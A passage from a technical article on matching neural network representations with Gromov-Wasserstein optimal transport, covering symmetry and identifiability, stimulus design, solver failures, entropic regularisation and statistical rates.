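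Identifiability fails on the uniform sphere, but Syrota and colleagues prove that it is *generic*, which means that an arbitrarily small change to the density can produce it and a small enough change can't destroy it. The proof uses the fact that a symmetry must preserve the density at every point. We can therefore break a symmetry by adding a small bump to the density at a point that the symmetry moves, without adding one where that point lands.

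On the uniform sphere, one bump breaks every symmetry that moves its centre, leaving the rotations about its axis and the reflections in planes containing that axis. A smaller bump away from the axis breaks the rotations and all the reflections except the one in the plane containing the axis and the second bump's centre. A third, still smaller bump off that plane breaks the last reflection. On a general surface, well-placed bumps break the continuous families of symmetries until only finitely many symmetries remain, and further bumps break those.

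The other half of the claim concerns a density with no symmetry. Any rotation far from the identity changes this density somewhere by at least some fixed amount. A small rotation changes it at a rate that depends on the density's slope, which can't be zero everywhere. A perturbation well below both limits therefore can't create a symmetry.

Syrota and colleagues avoid the stronger claim that almost every density lacks symmetries, because there is no standard way to measure the size of a set of densities.

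### Why permuted samples escape the problem

Suppose both models have encoded the same thousand points, drawn uniformly from a sphere, but we don't know which encodings correspond. The uniform distribution has infinitely many symmetries, but the sample almost surely has none. For two pairs of points to be the same distance apart, some point would have to fall exactly on a particular circle around another point. A circle has no area, so the probability of this is zero, and all the distances in the sample almost surely differ. With at least three points, no two points then have the same list of distances to the others, so only the true matching makes the two models' distance tables agree.

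Syrota and colleagues prove this for every distribution that satisfies their hypotheses, with or without symmetries. In their sphere experiments, they recovered the exact rotation from permuted samples of every distribution, including the uniform one, when they used at least three points. Once we know the order, a few pairs also determine the map for new points. On a sphere, three pairs suffice if the points are close together and in general position.

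This is consistent with the claim that more data can't break a symmetry. A random sample has accidental gaps and clumps. With permuted samples, both clouds have the same ones, which helps identify the true matching. Independent samples have different gaps and clumps, so the clouds share only the structure of the distribution. If the distribution is uniform on a sphere, that structure doesn't distinguish one orientation from another, and larger samples only bring both clouds closer to a uniform sphere.

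Exact recovery also depends on the two models having exactly the same distances between points. On a sphere of radius 1, a thousand points are about 0.1 from their neighbours. If we rotate all the points by any angle and match each one to a point near where it lands, the distances between points change by about 0.1. With 100,000 points, they change by about 0.01. In denser samples, the best wrong matchings therefore distort the distances less, so a smaller systematic difference between the models can make one of them the optimum.

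### Training that creates symmetry

Most researchers match representations by their Euclidean or cosine distances rather than by paths along a data surface, so the relevant symmetries are those of the cloud of representations, which training affects. Contrastive training pulls together the vectors of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes other vectors apart, usually on a sphere. Syrota and colleagues warn that this drives the representations towards the uniform distribution on the sphere. LeJEPA, a training method by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, has a regulariser that drives them towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Every rotation and reflection about the origin preserves both distributions.

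If two models reached that ideal, applying any rotation after the true alignment would give an equally good match. This is awkward because losses that impose a fixed geometry are also among the better reasons to expect two models to share Euclidean or cosine distances. However, training only pushes models toward the ideal, and real encoders still place similar inputs close together. With independent samples, a matching has to rely on whatever unevenness remains. Permuted samples don't have this problem, for the reason given above.

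### Nine hues and 93 colours

Experimenters can build a symmetry into their inputs without noticing. Xu and Kanan examine a brain-imaging study that used nine fully saturated colours, evenly spaced around the hue circle. In the HSV colour model, these colours form a regular nine-sided polygon, which has 18 symmetries (nine rotations, including doing nothing, and nine reflections). Matching every colour to the next one around the circle therefore preserves every distance between colours and gives a Gromov-Wasserstein objective of zero.

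Xu and Kanan show that judging stimulus sets by the smallest change any wrong relabelling makes to the distance table ranks two published colour sets in the wrong order. They measure the relative change, $\|D-P_\sigma DP_\sigma^\top\|_F/\|D\|_F$, where $P_\sigma$ shuffles the labels. Under CIELAB, a colour space designed to reflect how different colours look, the smallest change is 0.0794 for the nine colours. It is only 0.0025 for the 93 colours in another study by Kawakita and colleagues, which matched the colour judgements of different groups of people. The larger set looks worse because it contains near-duplicates, but exchanging two almost identical shades does little harm precisely because it barely changes the distances.

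They therefore propose the *catastrophic cost*, which is the lowest cost of any relabelling that moves at least half of the stimuli by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. For the nine hues, it is exactly 0 under the HSV model, and for the 93 colours it is 0.33. It stays at exactly 0 as the number of hues at full saturation and brightness increases from 6 to 72. Varying the saturation and brightness of nine colours raises it to about 0.2, even if the hues stay evenly spaced.

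To separate bad geometry from bad optimisation, Xu and Kanan ran their solver with between 5 and 320 random restarts on four sets of data:

| Data | 5 restarts | 320 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine points on a synthetic ring, mean displacement | 0.638 | 0.623 |
| Nine irregular points, same noise | Recovered | Recovered |
| People's judgements of the nine hues, exact recovery | 62% | 100% |
| People's judgements of the 93 colours, mean displacement | 0.155 | 0.052 |

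Displacement measures how far a stimulus lands from its true partner. Every solution on the ring was one of its 18 symmetries, with an objective value of 0. Picking one of these symmetries at random would give a displacement of about 0.64, so 64 times as much search barely helped. For the 93 colours, the matching always swapped at least one pair of near-duplicates, so it was never exactly right, but the errors became small.

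The human judgements of the nine hues are an exception. People don't perceive the hue circle as perfectly regular, and rotating their judgements gives a matching cost of 0.26, compared with at most 0.003 under the HSV model. The matching succeeded even though the stimuli were nominally symmetric. A catastrophic cost of 0 therefore shows that a set is unsafe only if the assumed geometry is correct. A positive value doesn't prove that the set is safe, because nobody can search all relabellings of a large set.

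Xu and Kanan then tested whether a better choice of colours improves matching in neural networks. They took 93 representations from various layers of 12 vision models. They split the units of each representation into two halves and tried to match nine colours as represented in one half to the same colours in the other. They kept the models, layers, solver and number of colours fixed, and changed only the colours themselves. They chose the new colours to maximise the catastrophic cost under standard colour models, without using the networks.

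| | Evenly spaced hues | Redesigned set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | 8.6% | 52.7% |
| Mean displacement | 0.415 | 0.034 |
| Catastrophic failures | 75.3% | 2.2% |

With the new colours, 68 representations went from a catastrophic matching to an acceptable one, and none went the other way. With nine colours drawn at random from the full range, matching still failed catastrophically for 15.1% of the representations. Most of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding a regular design, and the rest from deliberately selecting the colours. This is strong evidence that the choice of inputs matters, although two halves of one layer are much easier to match than two separately trained networks.

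### Breaking ties with features

If several matchings preserve the distances equally well, other information may break the tie. In *Breaking Isometric Ties and Introducing Priors in Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, Demetci, Tran and colleagues (2024) start with a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Turning it doesn't change the distances between the pixels of ink, so plain Gromov-Wasserstein can't tell the two digits apart. The researchers also found that the method sometimes swapped two clusters of cells completely when the two cell types were about equally common.

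Their method adds a second coupling, $Q$, between the columns of the two data tables, and minimises

$$\alpha\,E(P)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\sum_{a,b}\left(x_{ia}-y_{jb}\right)^2P_{ij}\,Q_{ab}.$$

Here $x_{ia}$ is coordinate $a$ of point $i$ in A, and $y_{jb}$ is coordinate $b$ of point $j$ in B. The added term is small if some pairing of the columns makes the matched rows similar. A researcher who knows that certain columns correspond can also penalise other pairings in $Q$.

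Under mild conditions on the data, Demetci and colleagues prove that a zero cost now allows only finitely many transformations between the two tables, whereas plain Gromov-Wasserstein allows infinitely many. On a dataset that measures both proteins and gene activity in the same cells, the average fraction of cells that were closer than the true match fell from 0.121 to 0.091. The matching used no known pairs, but they tuned the settings using the true correspondence, so a researcher without anchors should expect worse results. They also matched mouse and lizard brain cells, supplying the correspondence for 10,816 genes as a prior, which amounts to a set of anchors for the columns. With this prior, the method matched all six cell types that have a natural counterpart.

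Extra information breaks a tie only if it differs between the points that the symmetry exchanges. All nine hues have the same saturation and brightness, so adding those two values does not break the tie. Xu and Kanan note more generally that, when stimuli are evenly spaced, any feature that rotates with them has the same symmetries as the distances.

Raw coordinates can also fail to break a tie. If "dog" is $(1,0)$ and "car" is $(0,1)$ in both models, exchanging both the two words and the two neurons gives a combined cost of 0. If model B is instead a rotated copy of model A, as in the 45-degree example earlier, its columns have no one-to-one counterparts in A, so the added term penalises even the true matching. The method is therefore better suited to tables whose columns represent something real, such as genes, than to the arbitrary coordinates of two networks.

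### How much does "generic" promise?

The genericity theorem rules out exact symmetries for typical distributions, but an approximate symmetry can also make a matching fail. If one side of the first triangle is lengthened so that the sides are 3, 3.1 and 5, the true matching is the only one with zero cost, but exchanging $a_2$ and $a_3$ has a cost of only 0.0044. Changes of about 3% or less can then reverse the answer. If model B has 3.05 where A has 3, and 3 where A has 3.1, the wrong matching has the lower cost.

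Experiments by Xu and Kanan confirm that this happens in practice. None of the 93 representations was exactly symmetric on the nine hues, and all of them appeared to satisfy the uniqueness condition. The lowest catastrophic cost was 0.029 and the median was 0.123. Three quarters of the matchings still failed catastrophically, because small differences between the two halves of a layer were enough to produce the wrong matching.

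They also tried the kind of small change that the proof of genericity uses. They showed the same models twelve striped patterns at evenly spaced orientations, and 51.6% of the matchings failed catastrophically. Small shifts in the orientations raised the catastrophic cost in 92 of the 93 representations but had no reliable effect on the matching. Sixteen representations went from failure to success, and 12 went from success to failure. Making the spacing clearly uneven reduced the failures to 19.4%. The catastrophic cost is only a rough guide to such outcomes, because the striped patterns came closer to exact symmetry than the hues did and still failed less often.

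Real data aren't a random choice from all possible densities either. Mirroring photographs preserves the pixel distances between them, and many subjects seem about as likely to appear either way round. In Syrota and colleagues' experiments on photographs of faces, the failed alignments matched faces to their mirror images. Some researchers add a mirrored copy of every training image, which makes the symmetry exact. Features may also have near-symmetries, since directions that are almost perpendicular to one another are almost equally far apart.

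For features, the choice of inputs can create the ambiguity. If two features have the same activation on every input in a test set, no method can use those activations to tell them apart, and more inputs of the same kind won't help. Suppose one feature responds to French and another to accented letters, and the test set contains only English and French text. The two may be practically indistinguishable until the test set also includes Spanish. Xu and Kanan suggest choosing inputs that separate such features before matching, but they have not tested this on features of trained networks.

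## Will a solver find the true matching?

Even when the true matching is the only optimum, a solver may stop at a wrong one. In the 3-4-5 triangle, for example, the true matching, $a_1$–$b_2$, $a_2$–$b_3$, $a_3$–$b_1$, has a cost of 0. Suppose the entropic loop starts instead from $a_1$–$b_3$, $a_2$–$b_2$, $a_3$–$b_1$, which has a cost of 0.44. At this starting point, the linearised cost from the table $C$ is 0.89 for the wrong matching and 8.44 for the true one, so the next transport problem returns the wrong matching again. $C$ scores each pair by how well it fits the rest of the current matching, so the correct pair $a_1$–$b_2$ scores badly as long as $b_2$ is still paired with $a_2$. Fixing the error requires changing both pairs at once.

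The same calculation shows that all six one-to-one matchings of the triangle are *local minima*, which means no small change to the coupling lowers the cost. Earlier, the loop found the true matching only because it started from the fully spread coupling.

### Hard in the worst case

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so any minimum that a solver reaches is the global one. The Gromov-Wasserstein cost is never convex if each cloud has at least two distinct points. If points $a_1$ and $a_2$ in A are $d_A$ apart, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in B are $d_B$ apart, we can move a small weight $\delta$ from the pairs $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ to $(a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_2,b_1)$. The row and column totals stay the same, and the cost changes by a multiple of $\delta$ minus $8\delta^2d_Ad_B$. The $\delta^2$ term makes the cost curve downwards. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance*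 (Kravtsova, 2024) extends the result to costs that use a power other than the square.

Kravtsova points out that some non-convex problems of this type have fast algorithms, so non-convexity alone does not make matching hard. Many papers have called the matching problem NP-hard, but Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026) knew of no correct proof and supplied one in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*. Their proof holds even for two graphs with the same number of nodes, equal weights and shortest-path distances. They also show that, for one-to-one matchings, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum unless P = NP. A month later, Soh published another proof, found with help from Anthropic's language model Claude. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route through a network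 can visit every node exactly once and return to its start.

These worst-case results imply that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance (unless P = NP), but one could still work on the distance tables of trained networks. Some instances are easy. If two clouds have identical distances and every point has a different sorted list of distances to the others in its cloud, comparing the lists gives the matching. The distances of two real models agree only roughly, so we need experiments to find out how often a solver succeeds on them.

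### Seven solvers on ten classes

Schnaus and colleagues compared solvers on a small matching problem. They averaged the vectors that the vision model DINOv2 produced for each of ten classes of photographs, such as cats and ships. They then matched these ten averages to ten text vectors from the language model All-Roberta-large-v1. There are only $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ possible matchings, so they could compute the objective value of every one. They ran each solver 20 times, each time on a different random half of the photographs.

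| Solver | Classes matched correctly | Mean cost | Runs that reached the global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 6.5% | 1.81 | 0% |
| LocalCKA (linear approximation of CKA) | 18.5% | 0.53 | 5% |
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein | 33.5% | 1.31 | 0% |
| FAQ (local search over couplings) | 38.0% | 0.55 | 0% |
| MPOpt (from computer vision) | 94.0% | 0.33 | 90% |
| Gurobi (commercial) | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |
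| Schnaus and colleagues' own | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

FAQ closed about 85% of the gap between a random matching's cost and the optimal cost, but still matched most classes incorrectly. A fairly low cost is therefore weak evidence that a matching is correct.

Schnaus and colleagues tested entropic Gromov-Wasserstein on 12 combinations of image collection, vision model and language model. It reached the global optimum in at least 90% of runs for two combinations, and in at most 5% of runs for the other ten.

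The global optimum wasn't always the true matching either. Its accuracy ranged from 10% to 100% across the 12 combinations. In the worst case, the optimum matched 10% of the classes correctly, while LocalCKA matched 68% despite stopping at a slightly worse objective value (0.30 instead of 0.27). A better solver doesn't help here, because the error comes from differences between the models' distances. Anyone who knows the true matching can tell the two kinds of failure apart by computing its objective value. If it is lower than that of the solver's answer, the solver has failed, and if it is higher, even a perfect solver would not return the true matching.

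Trying every matching becomes impractical soon after ten items. The solver by Schnaus and colleagues adapts a 1998 method by Hahn and Grant that can prove a matching optimal without trying all the others. In each round, it solves $n^2+1$ ordinary assignment problems and uses the solutions to move cost from the quadratic part of the objective into a linear part, and from there into a constant, without changing the total for any matching. The remaining quadratic and linear costs are never negative, so the constant is a lower bound on the cost of every matching. The assignment problems also produce candidate matchings. If the best candidate's cost equals the lower bound, that candidate is a global optimum.

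On sets of classes from a larger image collection, this solver certified the optimum for up to 40 classes, while no other solver reached it at 20. These sets were probably favourable, because the researchers had used the known correspondence to choose classes on which the two models agreed well. At 100 classes, a significant gap remained between the bound and the best matching. Each round takes on the order of $n^5$ operations for $n$ points, so a round with 1,000 points would take about ten million times as many operations as one with 40.

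### What epsilon does

Clouds of representations are usually much larger than this, so most people use the entropic version, where the result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Two points in each model, both pairs a distance 1 apart, are enough to see the effect. Let $t$ be the share of weight on the matching $a_1$–$b_1$, $a_2$–$b_2$, and $1-t$ the share on the opposite matching. The penalised objective is

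$$2t(1-t)+\varepsilon\left[t\log 2t+(1-t)\log 2(1-t)\right].$$

The first term is 0 at either matching and highest at an even split. The second is lowest at an even split.

| $\varepsilon$ | Number of minima | Weight on the favoured matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | One | 50% |
| 0.9 | Two | 76% |
| 0.5 | Two | 98% |
| 0.1 | Two | Over 99.99% |

For $\varepsilon\ge1$ the objective is convex, but its only minimum is the fully spread coupling, which is useless as a matching. With a smaller $\varepsilon$ there are again two minima, each a coupling that puts more weight on one matching. Both are equally good in this symmetric example, but in the triangle five of the six minima are wrong.

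For larger clouds, Houry and colleagues argue that the penalty is strictly convex, so a large enough multiple of it outweighs the downward curvature of $E$. But a multiple that large pushes the solution towards the fully spread coupling $\mu\otimes\nu$. The penalty is zero there, so the objective at the best coupling $P$ is at most $E(\mu\otimes\nu)$. The penalty at $P$ is therefore at most $E(\mu\otimes\nu)/\varepsilon$, which shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ grows. If the clouds have no symmetry, $P$ still gives slightly more weight to some pairs, but this mostly reflects which points are central and which are remote.

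If $\varepsilon$ is very small, the arithmetic can fail. Sinkhorn's algorithm uses the numbers $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, and double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $e^{-745}$ to zero. For example, when nine evenly spaced points on a circle of diameter 1 are matched to an identical set from the fully spread start, every entry of $C$ is about 0.41. With $\varepsilon=0.0005$, the exponent is about $-823$, so every entry of $K$ becomes zero. Working with logarithms throughout avoids this.

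Xu and Kanan found no usable $\varepsilon$ for their sets of nine stimuli. Below about 0.001, the coupling underflowed to all zeros. This made the objective value zero, so choosing the run with the lowest value selected the runs that had failed. Above 0.001, the coupling was exactly uniform. They therefore used a solver without the entropic penalty. It repeatedly solves the linearised transport problem and moves part of the way towards the solution.

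Their result doesn't show that the entropic method fails on all small sets. The loop solved the 3-4-5 triangle with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is equivalent to 0.004 when the longest side is scaled to 1. On a regular ring, the entries of $C$ at the fully spread coupling are all equal, so the loop, which starts there, can't move away for any $\varepsilon$. This may explain some of the uniform couplings.

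### What the convergence proofs guarantee

The 2016 loop can oscillate when the cost function is unusual, so later work looked for algorithms that provably converge. Rioux, Goldfeld and Kato (2023), in *Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, found one for squared Euclidean distances. They rewrote the problem as a search for a matrix $U$ with as many rows as A has dimensions and as many columns as B has dimensions. For a fixed $U$, the rest is an entropic transport problem with an explicit cost, which Sinkhorn's algorithm can solve. They bounded how quickly the gradient with respect to $U$ can change, and used this bound, which depends on $\varepsilon$, to prove how fast accelerated gradient descent converges. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the steps have to be small too.

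The alternating algorithm by Houry and colleagues amounts to gradient descent on the same kind of matrix, with a step size that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. They prove that the squared changes in the matrix over all rounds add up to no more than the total fall in the objective. The smallest squared change in the first $t$ rounds is therefore at most that fall divided by $t$, and the changes tend to zero. Rioux and colleagues provide algorithms with guarantees for arbitrary finite distance tables, but these require an additional maximisation inside the search.

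Outside the convex range of $\varepsilon$, these theorems guarantee convergence only to a *stationary point*, where the objective is flat to first order. This can be a poor local minimum or not a minimum at all. In the two-point example, the even split is stationary for every $\varepsilon$, so a solver that starts there stays there, even when $\varepsilon<1$ and the split is a maximum.

### Many starts

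The simplest remedy is to run the solver many times and vary both the start and $\varepsilon$:

1. Scale the two distance matrices in the same way.
2. Draw a value of $\varepsilon$ from a chosen range, and a random starting coupling.
3. Run the entropic loop until it settles.
4. Check that the coupling has the right row and column totals, and compute its plain cost $E$, without the penalty.
5. Repeat, and keep the coupling with the lowest $E$.

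Leaving the penalty out of step 4 makes runs with different $\varepsilon$ comparable. The check on the totals catches the tables of zeros that Xu and Kanan encountered. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* introduces GWTune, a toolbox that supports this kind of search.

The number of starts needed depends on how often a single start succeeds. Xu and Kanan achieved 62% recovery with 5 restarts on human judgements of the nine hues, which implies a success rate of about 18% per start if the starts are independent. At that rate, failure is practically impossible with 320 restarts. If only one start in a hundred succeeded, about 300 would be needed for a 95% chance of success. For large clouds the rate is usually unknown, so a researcher can't tell whether the best coupling found is the best one that exists.

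Houry and colleagues mapped the local minima for one large problem, matching two poses of a human body. From 500 random starts they found 25 distinct minima, most of which swapped body parts, such as left and right limbs. The eight best minima accounted for 82% of the starts. More starts ended in the lowest minimum, which matched the limbs correctly, than in any other. This is encouraging, but a body has only a few parts to confuse, and a cloud of representations may have many more.

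### Comparing distributions of distances

A different remedy is to replace the problem with a convex one. For each point, list its distances to all points in its own cloud, including itself, and sort the list. The cost of pairing $i$ with $j$ is the mean squared difference between their sorted lists. In the triangle, $a_1$ has the list 0, 3, 4 and $b_3$ has 0, 3, 5, so their cost is $1/3$. The full table is

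| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| $a_2$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

These costs don't depend on the coupling, so the problem becomes ordinary optimal transport, a linear program in which every local minimum is global. The three zeros mark the true matching. In the first round of the entropic loop, the smallest entry in a point's row was at its true match for only one of the three points.

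The method also gives a lower bound on the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, known as Mémoli's third lower bound. For a fixed pair $(i,j)$, the sum $\sum_{k,l}(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{jl})^2P_{kl}$ is the cost of transporting $i$'s list of distances onto $j$'s with the plan $P$. Matching the sorted lists minimizes this cost, so the sum is at least the table entry $M_{ij}$. Multiplying by $P_{ij}$ and summing over all pairs gives $E(P)\ge\sum_{ij}M_{ij}P_{ij}$. No coupling can therefore cost less than the minimum of the linear program, and any coupling whose cost equals that minimum is a global optimum. With noisy distances, even the optimal coupling will usually cost more than this bound.

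Hur and Khoo (2025) analysed a close variant and proved that its only optimum is the true matching if no two points have the same list. This is a stronger condition than the absence of symmetry. Suppose $x$ is at distances 3, 4 and 5 from three other points, and $y$ is at distances 4, 5 and 3 from the same three. Then $x$ and $y$ have the same list, but no symmetry exchanges them. A symmetry that did would have to send the first point, which is 3 from $x$ and 4 from $y$, to a point that is 4 from $x$ and 3 from $y$, and there is no such point. The linear program can't distinguish $x$ from $y$, but the full Gromov-Wasserstein cost can.

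### A path from the linear program to the full problem

Syrota and colleagues combine the two objectives:

$$J_\beta(P)=(1-\beta)\,E(P)+\beta\sum_{ij}M_{ij}P_{ij}.$$

The first stage uses $\beta=1$, which is the linear program. The next three use $\beta=0.8$, 0.5 and 0, each starting from the previous stage's coupling with a smaller $\varepsilon$. The final stage is ordinary entropic Gromov-Wasserstein, but it starts from a much better coupling than the fully spread one.

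If the two models have exactly the same distances, both terms are zero at the true alignment. Without symmetries, this alignment is the only optimum for every $\beta<1$, so the optimum stays the same along the path. But the problem is no longer convex once $\beta$ falls below 1, and Syrota and colleagues do not prove that the path ends at the true alignment.

They tested the path on their sphere with three unequal concentrations, where the true rotation is identifiable. The two models had independent samples, and the solvers matched $k$ selected points from each. Gromov-Wasserstein alone, with the same gradual reduction of $\varepsilon$, ended more than 90 degrees from the true rotation in 4 to 8 of 10 runs at every $k$ up to 256. The path never ended that far away from $k=8$ onwards. The linear program alone had a smaller median error than the path for $k$ between 32 and 256, so the final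 stages don't always improve the answer.

The path helped less with photographs of faces. Gromov-Wasserstein alone failed in 10 of 35 trials. Using the path corrected three of these failures and caused no new ones. The remaining seven were all mirror-image matchings.

### Larger clouds and learned solvers

Trying many starts and following a gradual path both require repeated runs, so speed matters. The multiscale solver by Houry and colleagues matched two body surfaces of 177,000 points each in about six minutes on a laptop. It also makes random starts easier to explore, because each start is a linear map between the two spaces instead of a coupling. With 20 coordinates per point, the map is a matrix of 400 numbers, however many points there are. Houry and colleagues could try all 500 starts on a coarse subsample and refine only the 25 distinct results.

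Faster approximations can introduce errors. In the same tests, restricting the coupling to a low-rank matrix visibly degraded the matchings, and stopping Sinkhorn's algorithm after too few iterations biased the standard solvers towards the fully spread coupling. Even without such errors, the multiscale solver is still a local method, and Houry and colleagues say that finding the global optimum remains difficult in general.

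One can also train a network to produce the matching. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, lists work with Vedula and colleagues on scaling up unsupervised alignment in this way. They learn the cost matrix of an ordinary assignment problem so that its solution also roughly preserves the distances. That problem can be solved quickly and has no false minima, but learning the matrix is a non-convex optimisation, so training can still end at a wrong matching.

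## How many samples are needed, and how much noise is tolerated?

Even a perfect solver returns a wrong matching if it has too few points or if the two models' distances differ too much. Statisticians have studied both problems, and their theorems concern three different quantities. The first is the *value*, the lowest cost $\min_P E(P)$, which measures how different the two clouds are. The second is the coupling that attains this cost, and the third is the *overlap*, the share of points matched to their true partners.

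A good estimate of the value, the coupling or the overlap doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the other two. When a triangle with sides 3, 3 and 5 is matched to a copy of itself, the value is exactly 0, but the optimal matching may be right for all three points or for only one. If a matching sends each of 100,000 points to a close neighbour of its true partner, the coupling is nearly right, but the overlap is 0 because no point is matched to its true partner. Most of the statistical theory concerns the value.

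### The rate for the plain distance

Zhang, Goldfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, proved the first rates at which the value computed from samples approaches the true one. They put squared Euclidean distances in the matrices and draw $n$ independent points from each model's distribution of representations, which must lie in a bounded region. If $d$ is the smaller of the two dimensions, the expected error is at most a constant times

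$$n^{-2/\max(d,4)},$$

with an extra factor of $\log n$ when $d=4$. The constant depends on the dimensions and on the size of the regions. They also prove that for some distributions the error really does shrink this slowly.

In dimension 10 the rate is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the error takes 32 times as many points. In dimension 768 the rate is $n^{-1/384}$, so halving the error takes $2^{384} \approx 4\times10^{115}$ times as many. Going from one point to a million reduces $n^{-1/384}$ only from 1 to 0.96.

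The proof turns the problem into a family of ordinary transport problems. Once both clouds are centred, only two terms of the cost depend on the coupling. One is linear in $P$, and the other is $-8\|S\|_F^2$, where $S=\sum_{ij}P_{ij}x_iy_j^\top$. For any number $s$, $-8s^2$ is the minimum of $32(u^2-us)$ over $u$, which occurs at $u=s/2$. Applying this to each entry of $S$ introduces a matrix $U$ and gives the *dual form*

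$$\min_P E(P)=c+\min_U\Big\{32\|U\|_F^2+\min_P\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\big(-4\|x_i\|^2\|y_j\|^2-32\,x_i^\top Uy_j\big)\Big\},$$

where $c$ depends only on the two clouds. The gradient method described earlier searches over this same matrix $U$. For the statistics, the dual form means that the sampling error is at most the error in $c$, which is easy to bound, plus the largest error of an ordinary transport cost over a bounded set of matrices $U$.

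The rate is slow because of the spacing between sampled points. If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional region, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so a point's closest counterpart in an independent sample is also about that far away. The rate is the square of this distance, $n^{-2/d}$.

The proof that the rate can't be improved uses points spread uniformly over a ball, but representations may not fill all their dimensions. Summarizing later work, Rioux and colleagues note that the rate adapts to the intrinsic dimension of the data. If the representations of a 768-dimensional model lay on a 10-dimensional surface, the dimension-10 rate would apply.

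Two independent samples almost never agree exactly, so the Gromov-Wasserstein cost is positive even between identical models. A researcher therefore has to know how much of an observed cost would come from sampling alone.

One can also estimate the Gromov-Wasserstein distance without matching any points. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov-Wasserstein Learning*, repeatedly draw $k$ points from each cloud, record the distances between them, and compare the two resulting distributions of distance tables. With $k=2$ this compares histograms of distances, and with $k=3$ it compares random triangles. The result never exceeds the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, and the gap is at most twice the sum of two sampling errors, each measuring how well $k$ random points represent one of the clouds. The method is useful for comparing many models, but it doesn't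 show which points correspond.

### Why the entropic rate looks better

For the entropic version, Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension, so quadrupling the number of points $n$ halves the bound. The distributions can be unbounded, provided the probability of a vector longer than $r$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-r^4/2s^2}$ for some $s$. This condition holds for representations of bounded length but not for a Gaussian cloud.

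The rate is better partly because the entropic value is easier to estimate than the plain one. The penalty spreads the coupling over more pairs of points and changes the value. In the earlier example of two points a distance 1 apart in each model, the plain value is 0, but with $\varepsilon=0.5$ the lowest penalised objective is 0.34. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between the two values by a constant times $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small for the entropic value to approximate the plain one.

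A small $\varepsilon$ makes the constant in front of $n^{-1/2}$ enormous. It contains the term

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\right)^{9\lceil d/2\rceil+11},$$

where $d$ is now the larger dimension. In dimension 10 the exponent is 56. Halving $\varepsilon$ then multiplies the term by $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, and one would need $2^{54}$ times as many points to compensate. In dimension 768 the exponent is 3,467. This is only an upper bound, which Zhang and colleagues think could be improved, and the actual error may be far smaller. But the theorem doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. It moves it from the power of $n$ into the constant.

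Results about the coupling are weaker. Zhang and colleagues prove that as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, the optimal entropic couplings have a subsequence that converges to an optimal plain coupling, but they give no rate. *Neural Entropic Optimal Transport and Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment* (Wang and Goldfeld, 2023) bounds the error of an entropic coupling estimated with a small neural network, trained on batches of points, in place of Sinkhorn's algorithm. For a network with $k$ neurons, the error is at most of order $k^{-1/2}+n^{-1/2}$, times a power of $1/\varepsilon$ whose exponent again grows with the dimension. The bound applies to the blurred coupling and doesn't fully account for training that ends at a poor solution.

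### Confidence intervals and tests

A convergence rate bounds the average error, but a confidence interval or a test requires the error's distribution. *Limit Laws for Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment with Applications to Testing Graph Isomorphisms* (Rioux, Goldfeld and Kato, 2024) derives this distribution for large $n$. If each distribution has finitely many possible points, such as the words of a fixed vocabulary sampled repeatedly, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, because the points' positions are fixed and only their weights have to be estimated. Rioux and colleagues' 2026 work on discrete duality extends this from Euclidean distances to arbitrary finite distance tables.

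The error usually doesn't follow a normal distribution, even for large $n$. Several couplings may be optimal for the true distributions, and the sample determines which of them has the lowest cost. The error then behaves like the minimum of several normal variables, which is not normal. As a result, the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates the error by redrawing samples from the data, can give wrong confidence intervals. To test whether two distributions are identical up to an isometry, the 2024 paper instead simulates the limiting distribution, solving one linear program per draw.

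With entropic regularisation, the limit is normal and the bootstrap works if

$$\varepsilon>16\sqrt{M_4(A)\,M_4(B)},$$

where $M_4$ is the mean fourth power of the vectors' lengths after centring. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In the two-point example each $M_4$ is $1/16$, so the threshold is exactly 1, the value from which the only minimum is the fully spread coupling. For centred clouds of vectors of length 1, the threshold is 16, and no single squared difference in $E$ can exceed 16. The condition thus gives valid intervals for the value in a range of $\varepsilon$ where the coupling is nearly useless as a matching.

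### What independent samples guarantee

For independent samples, a consistency theorem by Syrota and colleagues comes closest to what a researcher wants. If their two hypotheses hold and the data distribution has no symmetry, the optimal coupling of the two samples converges to the true coupling as $n$ grows. The same holds for their weighted combinations of the Gromov-Wasserstein cost with the linear program. A map fitted to the coupling also converges to the alignment map if it is chosen from a suitably limited class of maps that contains the alignment map.

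The theorem covers only global optima, which solvers may miss, and it gives no rate, so researchers can't use it to work out whether 3,000 points are enough or three billion are needed. The overlap doesn't help either, because the true partners are missing and even the best available partner may be far away. By the $n^{-1/d}$ rule, neighbours in a 10-dimensional cloud are about half the cloud's width apart with 1,000 points and a quarter with a million. Fitting a smooth map to many imperfect pairs can average out some of this error, but Syrota and colleagues prove no bound on what remains.

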